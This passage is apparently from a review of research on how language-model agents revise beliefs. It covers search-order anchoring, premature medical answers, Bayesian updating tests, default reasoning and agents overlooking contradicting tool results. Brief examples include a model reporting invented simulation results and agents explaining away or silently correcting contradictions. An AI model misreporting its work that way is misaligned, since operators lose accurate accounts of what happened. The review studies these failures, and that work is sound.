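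The changed answers probably reflect sensitivity to small changes in the input more than any belief about the date. Moving the date by one day changed about as many answers as changing how many questions the computer processed at once. For research on agents, the result matters mainly for experimental method. A researcher who edits the evidence in a transcript and reruns the agent has to keep the date fixed, or some of the difference may come from the date.

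A user can also suggest a conclusion outright. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that agents could not rely on memorised facts. The agents could search by keyword, see short snippets and open full documents. In some runs the user named a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure, and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 15.2 to 43.5 percentage points in six of the nine models with usable results. The other three, all Claude models, showed no detectable drop.

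The six models went wrong at different points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna mainly failed to seek opposing evidence. It found at least one document supporting the correct answer in 76% of cases without the suggestion, but in 20.5% with it. With the suggestion, Luna put the suggested name into most of its queries, and a keyword search for a name tends to return documents about that name. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened the opposing documents about as often as before, but failed to weigh that evidence and gave more wrong answers. Xiao and Yu caution that deference to the user could explain these results as well as confirmation bias could.

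### The first results an agent reads

Xiao and Yu also tested whether the order of search results matters when the results themselves stay the same. In one task, agents had to find out who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always contained one document naming the right person, one naming the wrong person, and one irrelevant document. The researchers swapped the documents naming the right and wrong people and changed nothing else. Each agent could make three tool calls, counting both searches and document openings, before answering.

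In nine of the ten models, putting the wrong document first made wrong answers more common, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to establish the direction of the effect. MiniMax M2.5 had the largest increase, giving the wrong name in about 69% of cases when the wrong document came first and in about 3% when the right one did.

In a comparison condition, the agents had no search tool and received all five relevant documents in full, with one supporting either the right or the wrong candidate at the top. Here Xiao and Yu detected an order effect in only one model, Qwen3-Next, where it was 7.5 points. The two conditions differ in too many ways to establish that searching itself makes agents vulnerable to first impressions. The searching agents saw snippets and had to use their limited tool calls to read more. After one search and two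 openings, they might have read one document for each candidate, while the agents without search always had three for the right candidate and two for the wrong one. Xiao and Yu also reshuffled the remaining documents between the two full-evidence versions, and took those runs from an earlier stage of the project.

Agents often kept a wrong answer after opening correct evidence. The table covers the nine models with reliable results. Its last two columns include only runs in which the wrong document came first.

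| Model | Increase in wrong answers when the wrong document came first (points) | Wrong answers among runs that opened a correct document | Wrong answers among runs that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 12% of 175 | 100% of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 16% of 190 | 100% of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 34% of 165 | 51% of 35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0% of 58 | 43% of 142 |
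| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% of 198 | 100% of 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 69% of 193 | 29% of 7 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 22% of 159 | 100% of 41 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 4% of 192 | 100% of 8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 66% of 181 | 100% of 19 |

Opus 5 never gave the wrong name after opening a correct document, but it usually didn't open one. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always opened one and still gave the wrong name in more than two thirds of those runs. Because the agents chose what to open, the last two columns don't show how opening a correct document would have affected the runs in which they didn't.

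An agent that has read one document on each side has no strong reason to prefer either name. It would do better to search again or decline to answer, and several models often declined. GLM-5 refused to choose in 89% of all runs, which helps to explain its small order effect. The models with large order effects chose a name although the evidence was evenly divided, and their choice depended on the order of the results. This behavior fits premature closure at least as well as anchoring.

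### Notes left by earlier agents

When agents share a record, one agent's conclusion becomes part of the next agent's first evidence. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with copies of GPT-4o playing a paediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist. Their patient was a fictional child who developed severe obsessive behaviour soon after an infection. Medical specialties have long disagreed about whether an infection can cause such symptoms. After each visit, the agent wrote a note with diagnosis codes and a plan, and later agents read it. The researchers also asked the agents about their beliefs, but kept the answers out of the shared record so that they would not influence the other agents.

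Moore and colleagues report that, across their simulations, an early note generally had a strong influence on later agents even when later evidence contradicted it, and that hiding early notes weakened this effect. In their most systematic test, they varied the order in which the child saw the specialists, running each of six orders three times. The paediatrician's belief in an infectious cause rose most after the child had seen the rheumatologist, who was the most open to the idea, and stayed lower when the child had not yet seen the rheumatologist.

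Anchoring is not the only possible explanation. The specialists also ordered tests, so a different order of visits could put different laboratory results in the record, and a paediatrician who changed her mind because of those results would be reasoning well. Some of the initial scepticism also came directly from the paediatrician's role description, which listed guidelines and studies that cast doubt on the infectious explanation.

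An agent can also appear committed to different views depending on how the question is asked. At the third visit, the paediatrician agent still called itself "skeptical" when it had to pick a stance on an infectious cause. When asked instead for the most likely diagnosis, with the same clinical information, it named a broader form of the disputed syndrome.

GPT-4o is also an old model. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited results on 20 models and found that 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Newer agents could plausibly still pass on an early conclusion through a shared record, but this simulation is a poor guide to how large that risk is today.

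### Answering without enough information

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, apply the medical term to models. They define it as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", meaning that a model gives an answer, a recommendation or clinical guidance when it would be safer to ask for clarification, abstain, escalate or refuse. This definition is broader than the clinical ones because a model can meet it in a single reply, without having formed a hypothesis and then stopped looking for alternatives.

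Their main test used 990 multiple-choice questions from two medical collections, MedQA and AfriMed-QA. They removed the correct option from half of the questions and mixed these in with the rest. The instructions allowed the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. Five models still picked a wrong option in 55% to 81% of the altered MedQA questions and 53% to 82% of those from AfriMed-QA. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so least often and Claude Opus 4.7 most often.

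Handler and colleagues then added a safety prompt that told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The average rate fell from about 70% to about 48% on both collections. Four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the questions that did have a correct answer. Grok 3's rate fell the most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but it also began to abstain from questions it could have answered.

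The researchers also tested open-ended medical questions and had another language model judge the replies.

| Type of question | Premature answers, standard prompt | Effect of the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 861 ordinary health questions | 21% to 45%, depending on the model | Down 4 to 8 points |
| 191 questions that physicians designed to provoke unsafe answers | 59% to 91% | Down 9 to 20 points |

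Among the ordinary questions, the models did worst when a question lacked important details but contained no sign of danger. They answered 73% to 96% of these prematurely, compared with 5% to 36% when details were missing but the situation might be urgent. Models seem to be careful mostly when they see signs of danger, not merely when information is missing. An agent that believes it is in a harmless exercise could likewise fail to check that belief, since it sees no danger.

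These rates depend heavily on what counts as premature. For low-risk questions with missing details, the judge counted any direct answer as premature if the model did not ask for clarification. When a patient described recurring hand tremors, for example, Grok 3 listed possible causes, gave interim advice and recommended follow-up care. Handler and colleagues present that reply as premature closure, though many patients would find it useful. On the multiple-choice test, a model may choose the least bad option because exam questions nearly always have an answer. No physicians took the same tests, so the results cannot show whether models commit too early more often than doctors do.

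### Settling early and settling too early

Handler and colleagues looked only at finished replies. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs inside the model that an agent had settled on a course before it finished. They had Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, answer 100 questions by searching for and reading documents, and ran each question ten times with some randomness. At the fourth step of each run they recorded the model's activations, also known as hidden states. They then calculated two quantities for each question:

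similarity = average cosine similarity between the activations of every pair of runs

variability = standard deviation of the number of steps ÷ average number of steps

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the runs have already settled on the same course by the fourth step, their activations should be similar and the runs should vary little in length. Across the 94 questions with enough data, the correlation between similarity and variation in run length was −0.35, which is in the expected direction but modest. Similarity accounted for about 12% of the differences between questions in how much run length varied. The correlation also appeared in two other models and, more strongly, on a second set of questions, but it disappeared on the harder half of the original questions.

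Much of the link arises because runs that retrieve the same documents contain similar text, which produces similar activations and similar behaviour. The overlap in what the runs had read predicted variability better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for that overlap, the activations added no detectable predictive power.

The measure also failed to separate correct conclusions from incorrect ones. On 62 questions the model was right in at least 80% of its runs. On another 21 it was mostly wrong but tended to give the same answer each time. Average similarity was 0.903 in the first group and 0.932 in the second, a difference well within chance. The groups are too small for this result to prove that the two are internally identical.

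A prompt experiment is consistent with this. After the third step, the researchers told the model to commit to a strategy before continuing. The instruction reduced variability by 28% compared with neutral text of the same length, with no detectable change in accuracy.

Mehta and Datta use the term "premature commitment" only for cases in which settling early prevents a useful revision, and they observed no such case. The reading-time experiment on medical students had the same limitation. Comparing an agent's runs can show whether it has settled, but whether it settled too early depends on what the evidence supported at that point, which requires a separate test.

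*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) builds such a test into the task. An agent gathers evidence over several turns and then decides whether it can close a case. Reports from real investigations establish when the right answer is "cannot determine". This approach requires working out beforehand how much the evidence could show. For an agent's belief about its situation, that means knowing both whether its surroundings were real and what it could have concluded from the results it had read so far.

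## Tests of belief updating with a known correct answer

Nobody can say exactly how sure the shop agent should be after it reads the customer's letter, because nobody knows how often simulated shops include such letters. Researchers avoid this problem by using small artificial tasks in which the evidence fully determines the right belief. Some tasks use a known probability model, such as a biased coin, so that Bayes' rule gives the exact belief after every observation. Others use a puzzle in which each clue rules out some of the possible answers, or a set of logical rules that determines whether a conclusion still holds after a new fact is added. In these tasks, models update too little in some conditions and too much in others, and the results depend heavily on whether the model reasons before it answers.

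### A coin with an unknown bias

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapts an old psychology experiment in which people see a series of coloured chips and estimate, after each one, which of two bags the chips come from. In the simplest version for models, the instructions describe a coin with an unknown bias and allow only two answers, A for heads and B for tails. The model then sees 100 flips, one per message. Each message also gives the running totals and asks the model to predict the next flip. The researchers record the probability the model assigns to each letter. Because models sometimes favour a letter whatever it stands for, they also ask with the letters swapped and average the two results.

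If every bias is equally likely at the start, the ideal belief follows from a short formula:

ideal probability of heads = (1 + heads so far) ÷ (2 + flips so far)

The table applies the formula to a coin that lands heads three times in four. The last two columns use invented values to show updating too little and too much.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Ideal probability of heads | A model that under-updates | A model that over-updates |
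|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 67% | 53% | 85% |
| 20 | 15 | 73% | 58% | 95% |
| 100 | 75 | 75% | 62% | 99% |

Samanta and colleagues tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models usually moved their estimates in the right direction, but the smaller ones often stayed too close to 50% and the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The format of the evidence also affected accuracy. The smallest Qwen model was off by an average of 26.4 percentage points when it received one flip per message and 15.3 points when it received ten at a time.

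The wording of the question may partly explain the overshoot in larger models. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 75% of the time and has to predict the next flip should say "heads" every time. A model that does the same will put nearly all its probability on the letter for heads, even if it has estimated the bias perfectly. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions do not measure a model's belief directly.

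A second task separates learning a hidden fact from using it. The models were given up to 50 ratings from a film viewer who belonged to one of four types. They had to identify the type and predict how the viewer would rate another film. The researchers measured how far the models' probabilities were from the ideal ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the distance for the viewer's type fell from 61.4 to 45.4, but the distance for the predicted rating rose from 28.1 to 53.0. The ideal calculation used more detailed information than the models received, so some distance was unavoidable. That doesn't explain why the largest model did worse on the rating than the smallest, but a tendency to put most of its probability on the single most likely answer might.

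### Puzzles with a shrinking list of answers

In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If there are 64 equally likely answers, each starts with a probability of about 1.6%, and a question that splits the list in half doubles the probability of every answer that remains. A truthful reply never rules out the true answer, so an ideal player's probability for it can only rise or stay the same.

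*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, uses this property to follow a model's belief through the game. After each turn, the researchers read the log-probability that the model assigns to the true answer. They found that Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the questions, so poor questions were not the whole problem. Fine-tuning, or further training on the task, taught the models to update coherently. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) turns the same idea into a score for each turn:

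change in belief = log(probability after the turn ÷ probability before it)

A question that doubles the probability of the true answer scores about 0.69 with natural logarithms, and one that leaves it unchanged scores 0. The researchers measured these beliefs in two very small models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and used the score as a reward in training. If the score is negative after a truthful reply, the model has clearly made a mistake, but a positive score is harder to judge because the right size depends on which answers were still possible and how likely each one was.

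*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by giving the model the complete list of possibilities. Its benchmark, BeliefTrack, has two puzzles. In one, the model works out a hidden rule about triples of numbers, and in the other it finds a fault in an electrical circuit. After each clue, the model must name every possibility still consistent with the evidence, and a program checks its answer.

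A small example shows the three abilities they test. The hidden rule is one of the following: the numbers ascend, they add up to more than 10, or the largest exceeds the smallest by at most 5. The first clue is that 1, 2, 3 fits the rule, which eliminates the sum rule. The second clue is that 4, 5, 6 also fits. Both remaining rules allow this, so the model should keep its answer. A correction then says that 1, 2, 3 does *not* fit, so the model has to drop both remaining rules and bring back the sum rule. If a message adds that an expert is sure the numbers must ascend, the model should ignore it, because only the clues count as evidence in this puzzle.

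Xu and colleagues call the corresponding errors failed stay, failed update and failed isolation. The table gives the failure rates of Qwen3.5-9B, the stronger of their two main models. One remedy was to prompt the model to keep track of valid evidence, recheck every possibility and ignore noise. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Here the reward was the overlap between the model's list and the correct one.

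| Failure | Puzzle | No remedy | Prompt | Trained on the same puzzle | Trained on the other puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To preserve a belief | Rules | 47.0% | 49.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| To preserve a belief | Circuits | 43.2% | 47.4% | 12.1% | 20.0% |
| To update after a correction | Rules | 60.0% | 69.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| To update after a correction | Circuits | 62.7% | 63.5% | 15.9% | 21.4% |
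| To ignore noise | Rules | 83.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% | 41.9% |
| To ignore noise | Circuits | 95.4% | 81.4% | 16.3% | 34.9% |

The prompt made four of the six rates slightly worse. Training lowered all six, including the rates for noise, even though the training examples contained no noise. It also helped on the puzzle that the model had not trained on, so the model had learned more than the answers to one kind of puzzle. Without training, the model more often failed to update when a faulty clue and its correction were further apart. An agent faces the same problem when it learns late in a task that an early result was wrong.

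These rates are higher than the chance of failing in a single attempt, because the researchers ran each puzzle three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. A rate of 60% could mean that as few as 20% of the runs failed. In the tests of preserving and updating, any wrong list counts as a failure, even if the model never had the right one. A failure to ignore noise counts only if the model gave the right list without the noise. The older model, Qwen2.5-7B, had failure rates of 97% to 99% on all six measures. In a pilot test of the rule puzzle with noise, three much stronger models, including GPT-5.2, had error rates of 20.0% to 46.7%.

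Claims from supposed authorities were the most disruptive noise in the puzzle, but outside it such claims are often evidence. The shop agent, for example, had good reason to give its operator's word some weight. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter too strictly could become less responsive to legitimate feedback.

### Rules with exceptions

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests default reasoning, which is common in everyday life and relies on rules that hold unless something overrides them. It uses generated conversations about invented things so that models cannot answer from memory. Suppose a model is told that zorbs normally glow and that Mip is a zorb. It should conclude that Mip glows. If it then learns that damaged zorbs do not glow and that Mip is damaged, it should conclude that Mip does not glow. In the inheritance tasks, properties pass down a tree of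 categories unless something blocks them, and a block on one branch should not affect another.

The study tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, on 900 conversations. It measured how often a model kept its first answer when the correct answer changed during the conversation. It also compared accuracy on updates that support the model's current answer with accuracy on updates that defeat it.

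| Model | Kept first answer, default reasoning | Kept first answer, inheritance | Accuracy gap, default reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 5% | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini, with reasoning | 2% | 0% | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 22% | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 3% | 0% | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40% | 64% | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19% | 7% | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 34% | 22 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5% | 5% | 9 |
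| Gemma-4-12B | 12% | 14% | 8 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 3% | 2% | −1 |

GPT-5.1 appeared stubborn in default reasoning but flexible in inheritance, while Gemma-4-E4B was more stubborn in inheritance. Extended reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in Qwen3-32B. A model can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. GPT-5-mini almost never kept its first answer throughout, yet it answered correctly after only 20.3% of the updates that defeated its current answer. This could happen if it changed its answer late or switched to another wrong answer.

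The accuracy gap shows that a model fails to revise its answer, but not why. Sadhu and colleagues interpret the gap as confirmation bias. A model that repeats its old answer because it cannot work out the new one would also produce this gap, since it would be right after every supporting update and wrong after every defeating one.

In the default tasks, the models also had to say whether each update strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating updates as weakening, but it rarely changed its answer to match. This resembles the failure to act on a sound belief, except that here the conflict is between two statements. The labels can also depend on the order of the questions. Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning labelled 80% of defeating updates correctly when asked for the conclusion first, but only 41% when asked about the update's effect first.

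### Losing one reason for a conclusion

A conclusion can still be correct after the evidence that first supported it is withdrawn. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested how models handle this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, using a selection task. The rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C have scores of 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. When the user withdraws the statement about priority and asks again, the answer is still B, because B also has the highest score. In a matching set of cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the model should switch to that candidate after the withdrawal.

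Ten open-weight models all answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. When the models wrote a brief reason first, accuracy on the cases where the answer should stay the same rose to 74.5%, while accuracy on the others hardly moved. Two collections of logic problems showed the same pattern. A third, which involves keeping track of a changing situation, showed the reverse when the models answered without giving a reason.

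The models might have taken the withdrawal as a hint, because in ordinary conversation a person who takes back a fact and repeats the question often expects a different answer. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since telling the models to judge independently helped only modestly on the selection task and even less on average across all four tasks. In some written reasons, the model also wrongly treated a candidate who had lost priority as no longer eligible.

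An agent could make the same mistake about its permissions. Suppose it believes that a manager approved its edit to a file, and a standing policy also allows the edit. If the approval turns out to be for another file, the policy still allows the edit. An agent that stops has over-updated, although an observer who knew only about the approval would probably praise its caution.

### Both errors in the same model

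A test with only cases where the answer should change cannot distinguish good judgement from a readiness to change every answer. In the selection task, Qwen3-14B was right in 100% of the cases that required a new answer but in 17.1% of those that did not. Averaging also hides the problem, since the ten models' combined accuracy of 69.9% does not show which error they made.

Some models make both errors within one benchmark. In the DERELAB inheritance tasks, Llama-3.1-8B kept its first answer in 34% of cases where the correct answer changed. In the branching version of those tasks, it also wrongly changed its answer after 36% of irrelevant updates, compared with fewer than 1% for GPT-5.1. *AGM-Bench*, which tests seven models against a classical theory of rational belief revision in 2,400 scenarios, found that over repeated revisions the models held on to information the scenario had retracted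 and gave up beliefs the new evidence did not affect. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but deteriorated faster as the revisions continued.

A model playing poker can clearly respond to evidence and still update its beliefs by the wrong amount. Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's stated beliefs with ideal ones. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the ideal figure was 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct updates. Ilanyan and Jain call this belief inertia because the model changed its belief by nearly the same amount however strong the evidence was. Someone who looked only at the size of the changes would call the model too easily swayed.

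A useful test therefore needs both cases where the belief should change and cases where it should stay the same, with results reported separately. Where the correct belief is a probability, the test should also vary the strength of the evidence. For the invented shop agent, the test would compare its response to the working tracking number with its response to a message from the administrator. It would also include a control, such as the faster order page, that should hardly affect the agent's belief.

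### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these failures come from small or older models, or from models that had to answer immediately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how much difference reasoning makes. It used fictional worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model received the starting probabilities and the likelihood of each result for each class. It then chose experiments, read the results and stated a probability for every class.

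Without reasoning, all five open-weight models did badly. By the end, they gave the true class a probability that was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came very close to the correct probabilities, however many experiments they had run. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, identified the true class as well as the ideal Bayesian did. The remaining mistakes of all three models were arithmetic errors.

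A harder version had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run one, and it reported invented simulation results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal. An agent with a command line can also run code.

Given these results, an inability to do the calculation is unlikely to be why a current agent misjudges its situation. But in the protein task, the model is given every likelihood and is asked for a probability after every result. The shop agent would have to think to ask whether it was in a simulation, and then estimate for itself how often a simulation includes a letter from a customer.

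Filbry and colleagues also had the models play Twenty Questions about animals. Because the models had to supply the likelihoods themselves, the researchers could check only whether a model's beliefs were consistent with its own judgements of how well each reply fitted each animal. With reasoning, the best model stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also reports that models' updates moved further from the Bayesian ideal as an interaction went on. In the early rounds, beliefs decoded from inside the models followed the ideal much more closely than their stated beliefs did. An agent may take hundreds of steps on a single task, and none of these tests has found reliable updating over interactions nearly that long.

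## How agents handle contradicting observations in multi-step tasks

In a long task, an agent reads each result, writes a line or two of reasoning and acts again. Nobody asks it for a probability after each result, so it can pass over a contradiction without comment. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied this in text-only simulated households in *Seeing Isn’t Believing*. In their example, an agent has to put a clean knife on the countertop. It goes to a table and reads that there is a knife among the things on it, but then writes that it still needs to find a knife and goes to search a drawer.

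### Overlooked results in household tasks

Wang and colleagues counted the runs in which an agent overlooked a result in this way. They compared an untuned agent with agents trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate expert runs, and by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Successful runs with an overlooked result | Failed runs with an overlooked result |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 10% | 20% |
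| After supervised fine-tuning | 7% | 77% |
| After reinforcement learning | 7% | 70% |

These figures do not prove that overlooking results caused the failures. A failing agent probably takes more steps, which gives it more results to overlook. An untuned agent may also fail for many other reasons, such as giving invalid commands. But the problem seems to have become more common after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned agents in the study completed between 20% and 66% of these household tasks, so roughly 31% to 63% of all their runs would have contained an overlooked result, compared with at most 20% for the untuned agent.

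To find out what the trained agents believed at these moments, the researchers stopped a run at a chosen point and added a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They read the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. Since a model may lean towards one answer whatever has happened, they also asked the question without any transcript and subtracted that leaning:

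belief = (yes score − no score, with the transcript) − (yes score − no score, without it)

Finally, they reversed the sign if the correct answer was "no", so that a positive value always means the agent leans towards the truth. In an invented example, the question is whether there is a knife on the table, and there is one. With the transcript, the model scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 2.3. Without it, the scores are 2.0 and 2.1. The belief is (2.0 − 2.3) − (2.0 − 2.1) = −0.2, so the agent leans towards the false answer. In a check on 100 sampled cases, the probe agreed with the agent's next written thought more than 90% of the time.

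Wang and colleagues then collected 100 cases in which a trained agent had overlooked a result, and asked the agent the question at three points. Before the agent acted, the value was close to zero, so it had no firm belief. After it acted but before it saw the result, the value was clearly negative. Reading the result raised the value slightly but left it below zero. The researchers call this belief inertia.

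The last measurement covers only cases chosen because the agent's next thought ignored the result. Since the probe nearly always agrees with the next thought, a negative value after the result was almost guaranteed, and we can't use it to estimate how often results fail to correct a belief in general. The wrong belief before the result is not in itself a fault either, because the agent had not yet seen the evidence. The probe does show that the agents had formed an expectation by the time they acted, and that the result moved it in the right direction but too little, which is consistent with anchoring.

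In the same 100 cases, the researchers added a description of the household's true state to the transcript. The agents' beliefs became correct and they completed more of the tasks, so they could use the information once someone stated it plainly. The description may also have contained more information than the overlooked result, which would account for some of the improvement.

When Wang and colleagues cut the transcript to the last two turns, which still included the contradicting result, 95% of the cases still showed inertia, so a crowded transcript was not the main cause. Their remedy therefore has the agent predict each result and compare the prediction with what it reads, rather than only shortening the transcript. The agents they trained had at most 3 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to larger agents.

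### Unused evidence in laboratory tasks

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested larger models on scientific work. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas, many of them in chemistry. In one task, the agent must identify the metal ions in a limited sample of an unknown solution by adding reagents, measuring acidity and performing flame tests. In another, it works out the structure of a molecule from its spectra. Other tasks mainly require it to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation.

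The researchers then examined the reasoning in a sample of runs (619, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps of each run as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on. In a second pass, the model linked the steps to each other, for example a result to a hypothesis it contradicted. A result with no link to any later step counted as ignored.

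Agents ignored at least one result in 68% of the runs and made at least one claim that they never tested in 53%. In 71%, they never revised a hypothesis. They revised one in response to contradicting evidence in 26%. The models differed considerably:

| Share of runs in which the agent... | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignored at least one result | 81% | 77% | 35% |
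| never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| revised a hypothesis after contradicting evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The 26% figure is a share of all runs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent and it had no reason to revise its hypothesis. Science News reports that the agents successfully used contradictory evidence "only 26 percent of the time", which could be misread as a share of only the runs that produced such evidence. The last two rows of the table are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis in more runs than it left a contradiction unresolved, while GPT-4o did each about equally often. These results are less bleak than the account of N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, who told Science News that the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence is clear.

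The 68% figure also needs careful interpretation, because a run counts if it leaves even one result unused, whether or not that result contradicts anything. The rate was highest (82%) in tasks that follow a set procedure, where there is little to revise, and lowest (60%) in tasks that require testing hypotheses. Agents that run more tests also have more results to leave unused. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and used its tools most, has a worse figure than GPT-OSS-120B.

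Three experts reviewed 25 runs to check the labels, and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links. But they were judging labels the model had already produced, which is an easier test to pass than labelling the runs independently. One passage in the paper's appendix also gives the rate of revision after contradicting evidence as 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, far below the figures that the table and main text both give.

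Two runs illustrate the categories. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested the possible structures for a molecular formula and received a list of 20, including the correct one. It then kept guessing structures one by one without using the list. In another, it suspected that a compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum of such a compound. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured one had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations are approximations and can contain errors.

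In the second run, the agent noticed the contradiction, stated it correctly and then explained it away. The explanation was weak because, although a simulation may well put a signal in slightly the wrong place, the number of hydrogen atoms behind it follows from the structure. The invented shop agent explained away the customer's letter in the same way.

All these labels depend on what the agent writes down, and an agent may change its mind without writing that down. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes agents that planned their own research and moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to further hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and updating it. Such an agent might have taken the evidence into account, but a reader would find no explicit revisions.

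### Recovering without a remark

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026) measures whether an agent recovers from false evidence and whether it mentions the problem. The researchers took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They replaced one tool result that the answer depended on with a corrupted version, then let the agent continue from that point with uncorrupted tools.

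Across 3,175 such runs with three models, the agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, which leaves about 33% in which they were right and acknowledged the error. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually not when it was wrong and fluently written.

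Silent recovery could happen in several ways. The agent may have noticed the conflict and dropped the false fact without saying so. It may have used a later, uncorrupted result instead. Or it may have known the answer from training and never relied on the corrupted result, which is plausible for questions about Wikipedia articles. The agent recognised a contradiction and revised its belief because of it only in the first case, but a correct answer alone doesn't show which case occurred.

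Even if its answer is right, an agent that does not report a contradiction leaves the operator unaware that a tool returned something false. The false result also stays in the transcript, where a later step or another agent may rely on it.

### Noticing without recovering

Memory helps much less when the corrupted fact is private. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on online commerce workflows, where the facts are things like a particular user's interests. In their example, a user mostly watches local football, but one video mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. An altered profile tool returns "blockchain" as the user's interest instead of "local sports". Nothing signals an error, and the wrong value looks normal.

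The researchers chose 167 points in these workflows and prepared three versions of each. The transcript up to that point contained the correct value in one version, a plausible wrong value in another, and an obvious failure, such as an error message, in the third. The agent then continued freely. It could get the correct value by querying the original tool again, so every task remained solvable.

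| Version | Tasks completed, lowest to highest model | Runs in which the agent noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 72% to 83% | not applicable |
| Plausible wrong value | 28% to 40% | 21% to 34% |
| Obvious failure | 51% to 56% | 47% to 59% |

An agent counted as having "noticed" only if it explicitly identified the anomaly and took some related step, so silently distrusting the value was not enough. Silent distrust seems to have been rare, or at least ineffective, since the agent ended up with the correct value from the original tool in only 0.3% of the runs without noticing.

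*Tools Fail*, an early study from 2024 that gave models a broken calculator, treated detecting the error as the prerequisite for all later steps. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often failed after noticing a problem, even when they queried the tool again. In 57.8% of the runs in which an agent noticed a problem, the last value it got from the tool was still wrong. Agents that noticed a problem and queried the tool again completed 65.5% of their tasks, compared with 38.7% for those that noticed but did not query again. The agents chose whether to query again, so part of the difference may be due to easier cases.

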